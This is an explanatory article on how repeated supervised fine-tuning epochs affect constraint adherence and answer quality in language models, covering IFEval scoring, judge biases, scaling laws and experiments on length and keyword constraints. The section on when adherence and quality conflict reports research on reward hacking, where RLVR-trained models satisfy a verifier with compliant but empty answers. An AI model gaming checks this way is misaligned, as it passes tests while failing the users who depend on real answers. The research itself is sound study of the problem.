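# Repeated supervised fine-tuning and the trade-off between constraint adherence and output quality in language models

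## Fine-tuning epochs, output constraints and how each outcome is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained language model on example responses. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text. SFT narrows this to the kind of answer a developer wants by raising the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the example responses, given their prompts. Developers use SFT to give a model a house style, to teach it a task such as extracting names from contracts, and to make it follow explicit constraints, such as staying under 50 words, producing valid JSON or avoiding a certain word. Good examples cost money to write and check, so a training set may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and developers train on the full set several times. Each complete pass through the set is called an epoch.

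The number of fine-tuning epochs is easy to change, but both too few and too many can cause problems. With too few, a model may ignore a word limit, or put a friendly sentence before JSON output and break the program that reads it. With too many, it may meet every requirement but give answers that are stiff, repetitive or wrong. Whether this second failure appears, and how soon, depends on which of three outcomes a researcher measures: adherence to the constraints in the training examples, adherence to other kinds of constraints, or answer quality.

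### What happens in a training run

Each SFT example pairs a prompt with a response. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training library, sets out the procedure. The library joins the two texts, cuts them into tokens, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct tokens:

$$L = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T)$$

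Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position $t$, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. For prompt–response data, the library by default computes the loss only on the response tokens. The prompt is still part of the model's input, but a word limit stated there adds nothing to the loss directly, so the model learns the limit only from training responses that happen to meet it.

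In each update, the library computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight to lower it, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. With 5,000 examples and a batch size of 16, an epoch has 312 full batches and one half-filled batch. The library keeps the half-filled batch by default, so there are 313 updates per epoch and 2,504 over eight epochs.

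Most recipes lower the learning rate during training. Hugging Face's defaults are three epochs, a starting rate of 0.00002 and linear decay. The decay is spread over the whole planned run, so the learning rate after a given epoch depends on how many epochs were planned. A one-epoch run over 5,000 examples ends with a learning rate near zero. An eight-epoch run has covered the same examples after its first epoch, but its learning rate is still seven eighths of the starting value. Saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch of one long run therefore does not measure quite the same thing as training a separate model for each epoch count. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained separate models, each with its own complete schedule.

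Another confound is that going from one epoch to eight on the same examples increases both the repetition and the total number of updates. A developer with 40,000 examples could train on each of them once in 2,500 updates, nearly the same number as in the eight-epoch run. Only a comparison at a fixed number of updates isolates the effect of repetition.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

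$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension, called the rank, is 16, then $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million in $W$. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT datasets, with a best learning rate about ten times higher. The measure there was log loss, though, and the main comparison lasted a single epoch, so it doesn't settle whether the two methods respond alike to many passes. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two leave weight matrices with very different structure, which is a reason for some caution in carrying epoch counts from one to the other.

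Developers track progress by computing the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token on responses held out from training. A sample record in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for users of the company's training service, has a validation loss of 0.134. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per correct token. The service saves a checkpoint at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three, so developers can return to an earlier version if the model has begun to memorize its training examples.

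Overfitting usually means that a model's fit to the training examples keeps improving while some measure on held-out examples gets worse. The choice of measure matters. Validation loss is a weak guide to whether a model follows constraints, because it compares the model with one particular wording of the answer and weights every token equally. For example, whether a response stays under 50 words depends heavily on when the model produces the end-of-response token, but that token counts no more than a comma in the average loss.

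### Output constraints, and one request with three answers

An output constraint is an explicit requirement on the form or content of a response. Format constraints require, for example, a title or exactly four bullet points. Length constraints set a minimum, a maximum or a range, in words, sentences or paragraphs. Keyword constraints require a word, sometimes a given number of times, and bans exclude one. Banning a token is slightly different from banning a word, since a word may consist of several tokens and the same token may appear in permitted words. A schema is stricter than a request for JSON because it also fixes which fields the output must have and the type of each value.

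These requirements affect a response to very different degrees. A title adds one line and leaves the rest unchanged. A ban on commas changes the structure of most sentences, and a tight word limit forces a choice about what to leave out. The requirements are therefore unlikely to reduce quality equally.

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises and wants the explanation in at most 50 words. A model might answer:

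Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading has built gluten, a stretchy protein network, which traps the gas in bubbles, so the dough swells.

That is 30 words, and it answers the question. A second response might open with the same paragraph and then add another:

Warmth speeds up the yeast, so dough rises faster in a warm kitchen than in a refrigerator. In the oven, the gas expands further until the heat sets the crumb.

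The total is now 62 words. The explanation is, if anything, better, and it breaks the limit. A third response might run:

> Bread dough rises because of the process that makes dough rise.

Eleven words, well within the limit, and of no use to anybody.

A verifier, a program that checks whether a response satisfies a constraint, accepts both the 30-word and the 11-word answer. A reader who scores quality and ignores the word limit rates the 30-word and 62-word answers far above the 11-word one, which is empty. If fine-tuning moves a model from 62-word answers to the 30-word kind, adherence improves with almost no loss of quality. If it moves the model to the 11-word kind, adherence improves by the same amount, but the responses no longer contain an answer. An adherence score cannot distinguish these two cases, however carefully it is computed.

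Real training can also improve quality without improving adherence. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), methods for selecting the best training examples raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on constraint adherence, where training on the full dataset did better. Some evaluators instead include a basic quality check in the adherence score. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes a test that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it meets the explicit constraints. This rule catches gibberish but not the empty answer about dough, which is fluent English. It also makes a falling score harder to interpret, because responses may be failing either the constraints or the quality check.

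Adherence should be measured separately for trained constraints, which the fine-tuning examples demonstrate, and for new ones. If all the examples demonstrate word limits, a word limit is a trained constraint and a ban on commas is a new one. A developer who wants a single fixed format may care only about the trained constraint, while one who builds a general assistant needs both. Some constraints fall between the two categories. After training on limits between 20 and 60 words, a 200-word limit is the same kind of constraint with an unfamiliar number, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests that case separately. A constraint is also new only relative to the fine-tuning examples, since the model may well have seen comma bans in an earlier stage of its training.

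### Scoring adherence with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of constraint adherence, which uses constraints that a short program can check. The 25 constraint types fall into nine groups, including keywords, length, letter case, punctuation and format. To make the 541 prompts, the team attached one to three random constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

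IFEval gives four scores, which differ enough to matter. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a public implementation of the test, shows a typical prompt, which asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page on a medieval count in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A response might meet the length and highlighting requirements but contain one comma, in an opening line such as "Sure, here is the summary". It would score two out of three on instruction-level accuracy, which counts each constraint separately, and zero on prompt-level accuracy, which requires all of them to be met.

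Both of those figures use the strict criterion, under which the program checks only the unedited response. The loose criterion also checks copies with the asterisks for bold or italic text removed, the first line removed, the last line removed, or any combination of these edits. Including the unedited response, that makes eight versions, and a constraint passes if any of them satisfies it. Deleting the first line of the summary removes the comma, so the summary scores 100% at both levels under the loose criterion. Inspect Evals reports the average of all four accuracies, which here is two thirds.

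Zhou and colleagues introduced the loose criterion to avoid penalizing trivial slips, but warned that it also passes real failures. This is especially likely with maximum lengths. The 62-word answer about dough, for example, passes because the loose check deletes the second of its two paragraphs and counts only the remaining 30 words. The strict score is therefore safer for a study of word limits.

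The gap between instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy grows with the number of constraints in a prompt. A model that meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently, meets all three in 73% of its responses. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, its strict accuracy was 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. Two papers can therefore report "IFEval accuracy" scores that differ by ten points or more for the same model if they use different levels.

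IFEval's constraint types have been public since 2023, and developers have built training data around them. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as two billion parameters now score above 80%, and they attribute much of this to overfitting on the 25 types. Their own test, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types in seven categories, attached to 300 prompts drawn from unreleased conversations between users and chatbots. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every interrogative one. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt, and the scoring again has strict and loose versions. At its release, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose training included IFEval-style constraints, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Part of that gap may come from IFBench's constraints being harder, rather than from a failure to transfer.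 A high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model can follow new constraints unless one knows what the model trained on, and the same will become true of IFBench as developers train on constraints like its own.

### Scoring quality with a judge

A program can count the words in an explanation but can't judge how well it explains something. Some studies instead measure quality with tests that have a single right answer, such as mathematics problems. These tests are objective but cover only part of what makes a response good. For open-ended requests, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores a response or picks the better of two. Judges are cheap and fast, but they have biases that are directly relevant to constraints.

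*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several of these biases using pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one kind of response minus the share in which it picks the other, so zero means no preference. The largest bias, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges, was for markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose with the same content. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean it picked the formatted version 88% of the time. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time, on a sample of only 30 pairs. Preference for the longer response varied by model, from 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured shorter responses. Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, was a serious concern in earlier research but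 was 0.04 or less here.

The first two biases complicate constraint research. Training on a word limit shortens responses, and a judge biased toward length will score them lower even if they have lost nothing of value. The apparent trade-off between adherence and quality is then partly a result of the judge's bias. Training on a bullet-point format has the opposite risk, because the judge may give bullets higher scores that hide a real decline in content. A careful study compares responses of similar length and format, or at least reports the length and format of each set.

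Judges also tend to favor their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses of nearly equal quality across 20 models and found that more capable judges were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. The bias persists even with objective criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used IFEval's constraints and found that judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed response when it was their own. This could matter particularly for SFT, where the example responses often come from a stronger model. If that model is also the judge, it may give a student higher scores for copying its style more closely.

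Judge models are poor replacements for a verifier. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on responses to 842 instructions, where people or scripts had already checked whether each constraint was met. The rankings from the best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had a correlation of 0.609 with the true order, compared with 0.755 for human annotators. Most judges were much better at confirming satisfied constraints than at catching violations. They did best on numerical and format constraints, which a few lines of code can usually check, and worse on style. It makes sense to check word counts and schemas with a program and use the judge only for quality.

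### How many epochs developers run

Published recipes offer little guidance on how many epochs to use. Kopiczko and colleagues, in a paper mainly about repeating small sets of reasoning examples, collected the epoch counts of several well-known models. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 made two passes over more than two million examples. DeepSeek-R1's recipe uses two to three epochs of SFT, and Meta's report on Llama 3 gives only "multiple epochs". The reasoning model LIMO was trained for 15 epochs on a small curated set, and Muennighoff and colleagues ran five epochs on long worked solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues observe that such reports typically state the number without testing alternatives. The datasets also differ greatly in size, so 15 epochs for LIMO may well mean fewer updates than two for Olmo 3.

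OpenAI has published more direct advice. Its guide to SFT reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples, a dataset size at which repetition is hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends starting with the default number of epochs, which the service picks based on the size of the dataset. It then advises adding one or two epochs if the model "doesn't follow the training data as much as expected", and removing one or two if it "becomes less diverse than expected". OpenAI says that adding epochs is more common for tasks with a single ideal answer or a few similar ones, such as classification or structured parsing, and that removing them is more common for tasks with many good answers.

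OpenAI offers no measurements to support this advice, and the group of customers who can use it is shrinking. According to the company's *Deprecations*, the fine-tuning service closed in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers who fine-tune open models still have to choose how many epochs to train. The advice is hardest to apply to a request like the one about bread dough. It favors more epochs if the model keeps breaking the word limit, which has one correct outcome, but fewer for the explanation, which has many good versions.

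## What theory predicts about repeating the same examples

Developers who add epochs to improve adherence are relying on an indirect mechanism, because the SFT loss contains no term for the constraint. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint that the prompt states along with it, and $y$ the example response, with $y_t$ its token at position $t$. By the chain rule of probability, the token log-probabilities that make up the loss add up to the log-probability of the whole response:

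$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, c)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the example response a probability of 1, whether or not that response obeys the constraint.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the effect on a single token. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of token $v$ at position $t$ is

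$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,v}} = p_{t,v} - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the example's own token and 0 for every other token. Suppose every example avoids commas, and at some point the example continues with "and". The model gives "and" a probability of 0.5, a comma 0.2 and "while" 0.2. The update raises the score of "and" with a strength of 0.5 and lowers the other two with a strength of 0.2 each, although a comma would break the ban and "while" would have been fine.

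Training treats a comma and "while" differently only over many examples. A comma is never the correct token, so every update lowers its probability, whereas "while" is correct in some places, and updates there raise its probability again. The model learns the ban as a statistical regularity of the examples, just as it learns their tone and usual opening phrases. It learns their faults the same way, so if one example in ten contains a stray comma, a model that fits the examples perfectly will break the ban too.

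### Which regularities a model learns first

When the gradients from a batch of examples are combined, the parts that favor particular wording partly cancel, while the parts that all the examples share add up. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, tested this on mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the gradient with one computed on shuffled labels, from which the model can learn only the format. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 updates the similarity had fallen to about 0.2, and the model was learning the content of the task.

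By then the format had also spread to tasks that didn't call for it. After 300 updates, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt included an example of a proper answer. The same could happen with an output constraint. If every fine-tuning example obeys a comma ban, a model can fit the examples equally well by dropping commas whether or not the prompt asks for it.

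Learning can also be abrupt. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed roughly flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The average loss curve was smooth because these drops happened at different times, many of them early and progressively fewer later. For some tokens, the drop never happened. If fine-tuning works similarly, adherence to a single constraint could jump between two checkpoints while the validation loss declines smoothly.

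Models may fail to learn some examples however long they train. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the examples in ten fine-tuning datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them after the training loss had converged. On average, the models still failed consistently on 15.3% of the examples they had trained on. Extra epochs made little difference where a model lacked the background knowledge. Where training had been too short for rare or complex patterns, continuing until validation performance stopped improving raised accuracy by just under two points.

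Counting is probably a regularity that models learn only imperfectly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) asked 11 models how many words a sentence contained. They were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time on average for ten. When models had to write to an exact length, *TASE* (2025) reports accuracy below 10% for requests longer than 75 words, though one model handled lengths up to 250, so the problem isn't inherent to language models. A maximum length is easier to meet than an exact one, because a model can comply without counting by always stopping early. That would improve adherence but leave out content that would have fit.

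Constraints that require planning raise a different problem, which comes from training the model to predict each token from the example's own earlier tokens (teacher forcing). *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how this can prevent a model from learning to plan. The task is to find a path through a graph in which several arms lead out from a central node and only one reaches the goal. Once the first step is given, the model can read each later node off the list of edges without looking for the goal. This shortcut fits nearly every token in the training examples, which leaves very little signal for learning the first step, the only one that needs planning. Transformer and Mamba models both failed on new graphs of the same kind, despite their quite different architectures.

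Writing an explanation in at most 50 words has a somewhat similar structure. The writer of a training example has already decided what to leave out by the end of the first sentence, and a model can predict much of the rest from that sentence. More epochs may strengthen this shortcut without teaching the model to decide what to leave out. It is unclear how far the graph result extends to ordinary prose. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that models form internal representations of units longer than a token and plan ahead.

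### Why adherence levels off

Even if training keeps reducing the error rate by the same factor, adherence eventually flattens. Suppose a response has $n$ points at which it can break the constraint, such as the places where a comma would fit, and the model errs at each with probability $e$, independently of the others. The response complies only if the model gets every point right:

$$P(\text{adherence}) = (1-e)^n$$

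With $n = 50$, an error rate of 0.01 gives adherence of about 0.61, and a rate of 0.002 gives about 0.90. That fivefold reduction adds 30 percentage points. Another one, to 0.0004, adds fewer than eight. The level also depends strongly on the number of risky points:

| Error rate per point | Adherence, 10 points | Adherence, 50 points | Adherence, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 8% | 0% |
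| 0.01 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.002 | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.0004 | 99.6% | 98% | 92% |

Adherence could therefore level off at different times in two experiments simply because one uses longer responses. It can also stall well below 100% if the error rate stops falling. If the error rate stays at 0.002 per risky point, perhaps because some training examples break the rule, adherence will stay at about 90% on responses with 50 risky points, however many epochs the model trains for.

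Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss the same formula as a model of the chance of reproducing a single correct answer token by token. It assumes that every point carries the same risk and that errors at different points are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the equal-risk assumption, arguing that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. It separates $k$ key tokens from the rest:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

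If a response has 50 points, five of them key with an error rate of 0.05 and the others with a rate of 0.001, adherence is 0.74, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for the average error rate. The two formulas diverge as responses get longer. With 100 points, the same five of them key, adherence falls only to 0.70, while the simple formula predicts 0.55 if it keeps the average error rate from the 50-point case.

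Errors are not independent when they cluster in some responses. Suppose a model breaks the comma ban in only one response out of ten, making an error at 10% of the points in that response. The average error rate is still 0.01, but adherence is 0.90 rather than the 0.61 expected under independence, because most of the errors fall in responses that have already failed.

Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulate when a model continues from its own text instead of a correct example. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes this effect in its theory by adding each new error to the drift from earlier ones. An error rate measured on example text may therefore be too low for text that the model generates. The formula hardly fits a word limit, because a long opening sentence doesn't break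 the limit and the model can still compensate by stopping sooner.

### How validation loss can rise while the top choices stay the same

Take ten tokens from a held-out response. At an early checkpoint, the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.6 and the tenth 0.2. After more epochs, it gives the nine 0.9 and the tenth 0.001. The mean loss goes from

$$\frac{9(-\log 0.6) - \log 0.2}{10} \approx 0.62 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{9(-\log 0.9) - \log 0.001}{10} \approx 0.79$$

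Suppose that at nine of ten positions, the held-out token is the model's top choice at both checkpoints. At the tenth, another token is the top choice, and its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.99. A model that always picks its most probable token makes the same ten choices at both checkpoints, but its validation loss rises by 27%. The tenth position accounts for 88% of the new total.

If the tenth token is "swells" and the model now prefers "expands", the change does no harm to the answer. The model has lost an alternative, which matters more to a developer who samples varied responses than to one who always takes the top choice. Adherence could easily stay the same or improve. The loss can also miss real problems. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* found that perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, fails to capture the errors that build up during generation.

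The loss on the fine-tuning examples can be similarly uneven, and this affects what the model learns in later epochs. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that after SFT on long reasoning examples, a small tail of high-loss tokens supplied the main training signal. Some of those tokens marked important turns in the reasoning, but others may be incidental wording. *ProFit* (2026) tested models trained only on low-probability tokens. With the probability cutoff at 0.1, scores on two sets of mathematics problems peaked early and then fell between epochs three and five, which the paper attributes to overfitting on inessential expressions. On IFEval, models trained on low-probability tokens stayed below 30%, against about 50% for those trained on high-probability tokens. Ordinary SFT trains on both kinds of token, so any such harm should be milder.

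### The falling value of repeated pretraining data

The best-known attempt to put a number on repetition comes from pretraining. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to about nine billion parameters, on subsets of the web-text dataset C4. They asked how much fresh text would lower the loss as much as a given number of passes over the same text. Their model assumes that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Summing the series and approximating it with an exponential gives the effective amount of data

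$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave $R^{*} \approx 15.4$.

Four epochs mean three repetitions, so $D' = U + 15.4\,U(1 - e^{-3/15.4}) \approx 3.7U$, almost as much as four times the unique data. Eight passes are worth 6.6 times the data and 16 passes 10.6 times. The multiple never exceeds 16.4, however many passes are made. In a direct comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on four times as much unique text, which matches the early part of the curve.

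If the law held for SFT, eight epochs on 5,000 examples would be worth about 33,000 fresh examples, not far short of the 40,000 that the model processes. There are several reasons to doubt this. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs in which too many epochs had made the loss worse, because their formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it predicts too low a loss at high repetition. The simplest version of their alternative counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a penalty

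$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model relative to the unique data. In their experiments that ratio was at most 20 parameters per token. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens has 8,000. Nobody should apply the fitted penalty that far outside its range, particularly to a model that is already pretrained, but the direction is a warning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss did start to rise after too many repetitions, in fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

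The constant of 15.4 isn't universal either. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a form of linear regression, the number of useful epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and reports the same pattern in language model pretraining. This suggests that a small fine-tuning set should stop helping after fewer epochs. The gap between repeats also matters. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on mathematical text, mixing in other text to vary this gap. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked at about 30 epochs when the gap was 0.85 billion tokens and at about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. A fine-tuning set of a million tokens repeats after a much shorter gap than either.

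The law also defines effective data by held-out loss, mostly on ordinary prose, in a model that starts with random weights, so it doesn't measure adherence to constraints. A model being fine-tuned can already write a short paragraph, and may need only a few hundred updates before it does so consistently. Its adherence could level off within one epoch, long before the point where the law predicts that repeated data loses much of its value.

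### When adherence and quality conflict

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use Bayes' rule to separate obeying a constraint from answering the request. The joint probability of a response and a constraint, given the request, factors in two ways:

$$p(y \mid x,c)\, p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid y,x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by $p(c \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

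$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(c \mid y,x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The final term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The term $\log p(c \mid y,x)$ is higher for responses that obey the constraint. The term $\log p(y \mid x)$ is higher for responses that would be probable if the request had no constraint, and is a rough proxy for quality.

For a constraint that a program can check, $p(c \mid y,x)$ can be treated as 1 if the response complies and 0 if it doesn't. The equation then removes the model's usual answers that break the rule and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that, with no word limit, a model explains why dough rises with something like the 62-word answer 90% of the time, the good 30-word answer 9% of the time and the empty 11-word answer 1% of the time. Under a 50-word limit, it should give the 30-word answer 90%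 of the time and the 11-word answer 10%.

Adherence and quality conflict when the responses that comply with a constraint are worse than the ones it rules out. The conflict is slight for a 50-word limit, which still allows a good explanation, but under a four-word limit even a perfect model would have to give a thin answer. Requiring a title barely lowers quality, since nearly any good answer can have one. In the dough example, 10% of ordinary answers already comply. That share indicates how much the model's behavior has to change, but it doesn't measure the loss of quality, because an unusual answer may be just as good.

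Training can create a conflict between compliance and quality even when the constraint itself does not. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a model generate responses and rewards those that a verifier accepts. This reward covers only the compliance term, so the 30-word and 11-word answers receive the same reward, and Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell when models were trained this way. Rewarding $\log p(y \mid x)$ directly is not a simple fix, because in their tests it led to repeated phrases, which are highly probable but useless.

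SFT has no such gap if its examples both comply and answer well, because imitating them improves both. The early epochs should therefore raise adherence and quality together. What later epochs do follows from splitting the loss on a compliant example into two parts:

$$L = -\log P(\text{comply} \mid x,c) - \log p(y \mid \text{comply}, x, c)$$

The first part of the loss depends only on how often the model complies with this prompt, and the second on the probability it gives this particular response among all compliant ones. At 90% adherence, perfect compliance would reduce the loss by only 0.11. If the example has 40 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the total loss is about 20. Nearly everything left to learn is therefore the content and wording of the examples. Some of that will carry over to new requests and some is accidental phrasing, so further epochs can make answers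 worse even when the constraint allows plenty of good ones.

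## Experiments that track a trained constraint from epoch to epoch

The most direct way to measure how repetition affects adherence is to fine-tune a model on examples that satisfy a constraint, save checkpoints during training and test each one on new prompts. Few published experiments do this, and fewer also score the quality of the responses at the same checkpoints. The experiments described here cover a required word, response length, a JSON schema, citations and a conversational tone. One epoch on the largest training set contains as many examples as 31 epochs in the required-word experiment.

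### A required word

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) tried to make the smallest GPT-2 model use the word "amazing" in everything it wrote. The model has only a little over 100 million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the design is unusually clean. They generated a million samples from the model and kept the 4,600 (about one in 217) that contained the word. They held out 500 of these, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and plotted the validation loss alongside the share of newly generated samples that contained "amazing".

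Because the training samples came from GPT-2 itself, it is clear what a perfect result would look like. As in the Bayes calculation for the word limit, the ideal model would drop every sample that breaks the rule and scale up the rest, here by a factor of 217. Its text would read just like the samples that GPT-2 already produces when it happens to use the word. To measure how far a model has moved from the original, Khalifa and colleagues use the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the new and old models give to the new model's text. For the ideal model this is

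$$\log 217 \approx 5.4$$

for a whole sample, which is the minimum for any model that always satisfies the constraint.

At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the fine-tuned model's new samples contained the word. The share tended to be higher at checkpoints where the validation loss had risen again. Khalifa and colleagues took this rise as a sign that the model was memorizing its training samples. A model that has memorized about 4,100 texts gives them far more probability than GPT-2 did, so it has moved much further from the original than the constraint requires. They concluded that fully satisfying the constraint is probably linked to overfitting, and that it may be hard to impose some constraints strictly while staying close to the original model.

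That link is weaker than it looks, because compliance makes up so little of the validation loss. Raising compliance from 56% to 100% could lower the loss by only $-\log 0.56 \approx 0.58$ over an entire sample, and slightly worse predictions of the other words would cancel that out. The minimum mostly reflects when those other predictions stop improving. Khalifa and colleagues didn't score text quality in this experiment, so the later checkpoints may still have produced good sentences.

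They also describe a constraint that no amount of ordinary training would teach. A program turns each sentence into a scrambled number (a hash) and accepts half of the possible numbers. Half of all ordinary sentences would comply, compared with one in 217 for the "amazing" constraint, but the accepted sentences have nothing in common that a model could learn, so it could do well only by repeating sentences it had memorized.

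### Response length

Length is a convenient constraint to train because any response satisfies some length requirement. A developer can count the words in each response in an existing dataset and add that number to the prompt. Every example then complies, without filtering or rewriting the responses.

In *Hansel*, Song, Lee and Ko (2024) prepared four datasets in this way, two of news summaries and two of dialogue. They trained one version of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with the target only in the prompt. For another version, they also inserted special tokens into the responses, one every 20 words, to count down the words remaining. The model learns to produce these tokens as it writes, and the user never sees them. On one of the summary datasets, where summaries average about 50 words, the version without the countdown missed the target by an average of 1.56 words after two epochs,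 and the version with it missed by 0.39. A model fine-tuned without any length target missed by almost 15.

Song and colleagues also varied the number of epochs for the countdown version, measuring both length error and quality. For quality they used ROUGE-L, which scores a response by the longest sequence of words it shares with a human-written reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Averaged over the four datasets, both measures were best between the second and fourth epochs and then slowly got worse. Song and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting and used two epochs for their main experiments.

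This is one of the few cases where adherence declines with more training, but the decline may not matter much in practice. Song and colleagues plot each measure relative to its value after two epochs, when the average error was between 0.05 and 0.39 words. Even if the error had doubled by the last epoch, it would still have averaged less than one word. The best number of epochs could also have been quite different for one of the datasets, which the averages would not show.

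Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, ran a longer experiment with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for ten epochs of 128,000 examples each, using questions and ChatGPT responses from a public dataset called UltraChat. The prompts specified the number of characters, the number of letters, the time needed to read the response aloud or its width in print. On 1,280 new prompts, the average deviation from the target changed as follows:

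| Epochs | Average deviation from the target length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 108% |
| 1 | 7.61% |
| 3 | 6.05% |
| 10 | 5.35% |

The first epoch removed about 100 percentage points of error, the next two removed 1.6, and the last seven removed 0.7. After the third epoch, the deviation sometimes rose from one checkpoint to the next. Schenke and Baumann judged the later gains too small to justify the training time and continued with the three-epoch model. With so many examples, though, even the first epoch was a substantial training run, so the result does not justify stopping after three epochs on a dataset of 500 examples.

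Training ran for ten epochs partly to test whether better length control would come with worse responses, but quality scores for each epoch were not published. The quality comparison uses models that had three epochs of SFT followed by ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it can't show how epochs four to ten affected quality. ORPO roughly halved the remaining length error, to 3.12%.

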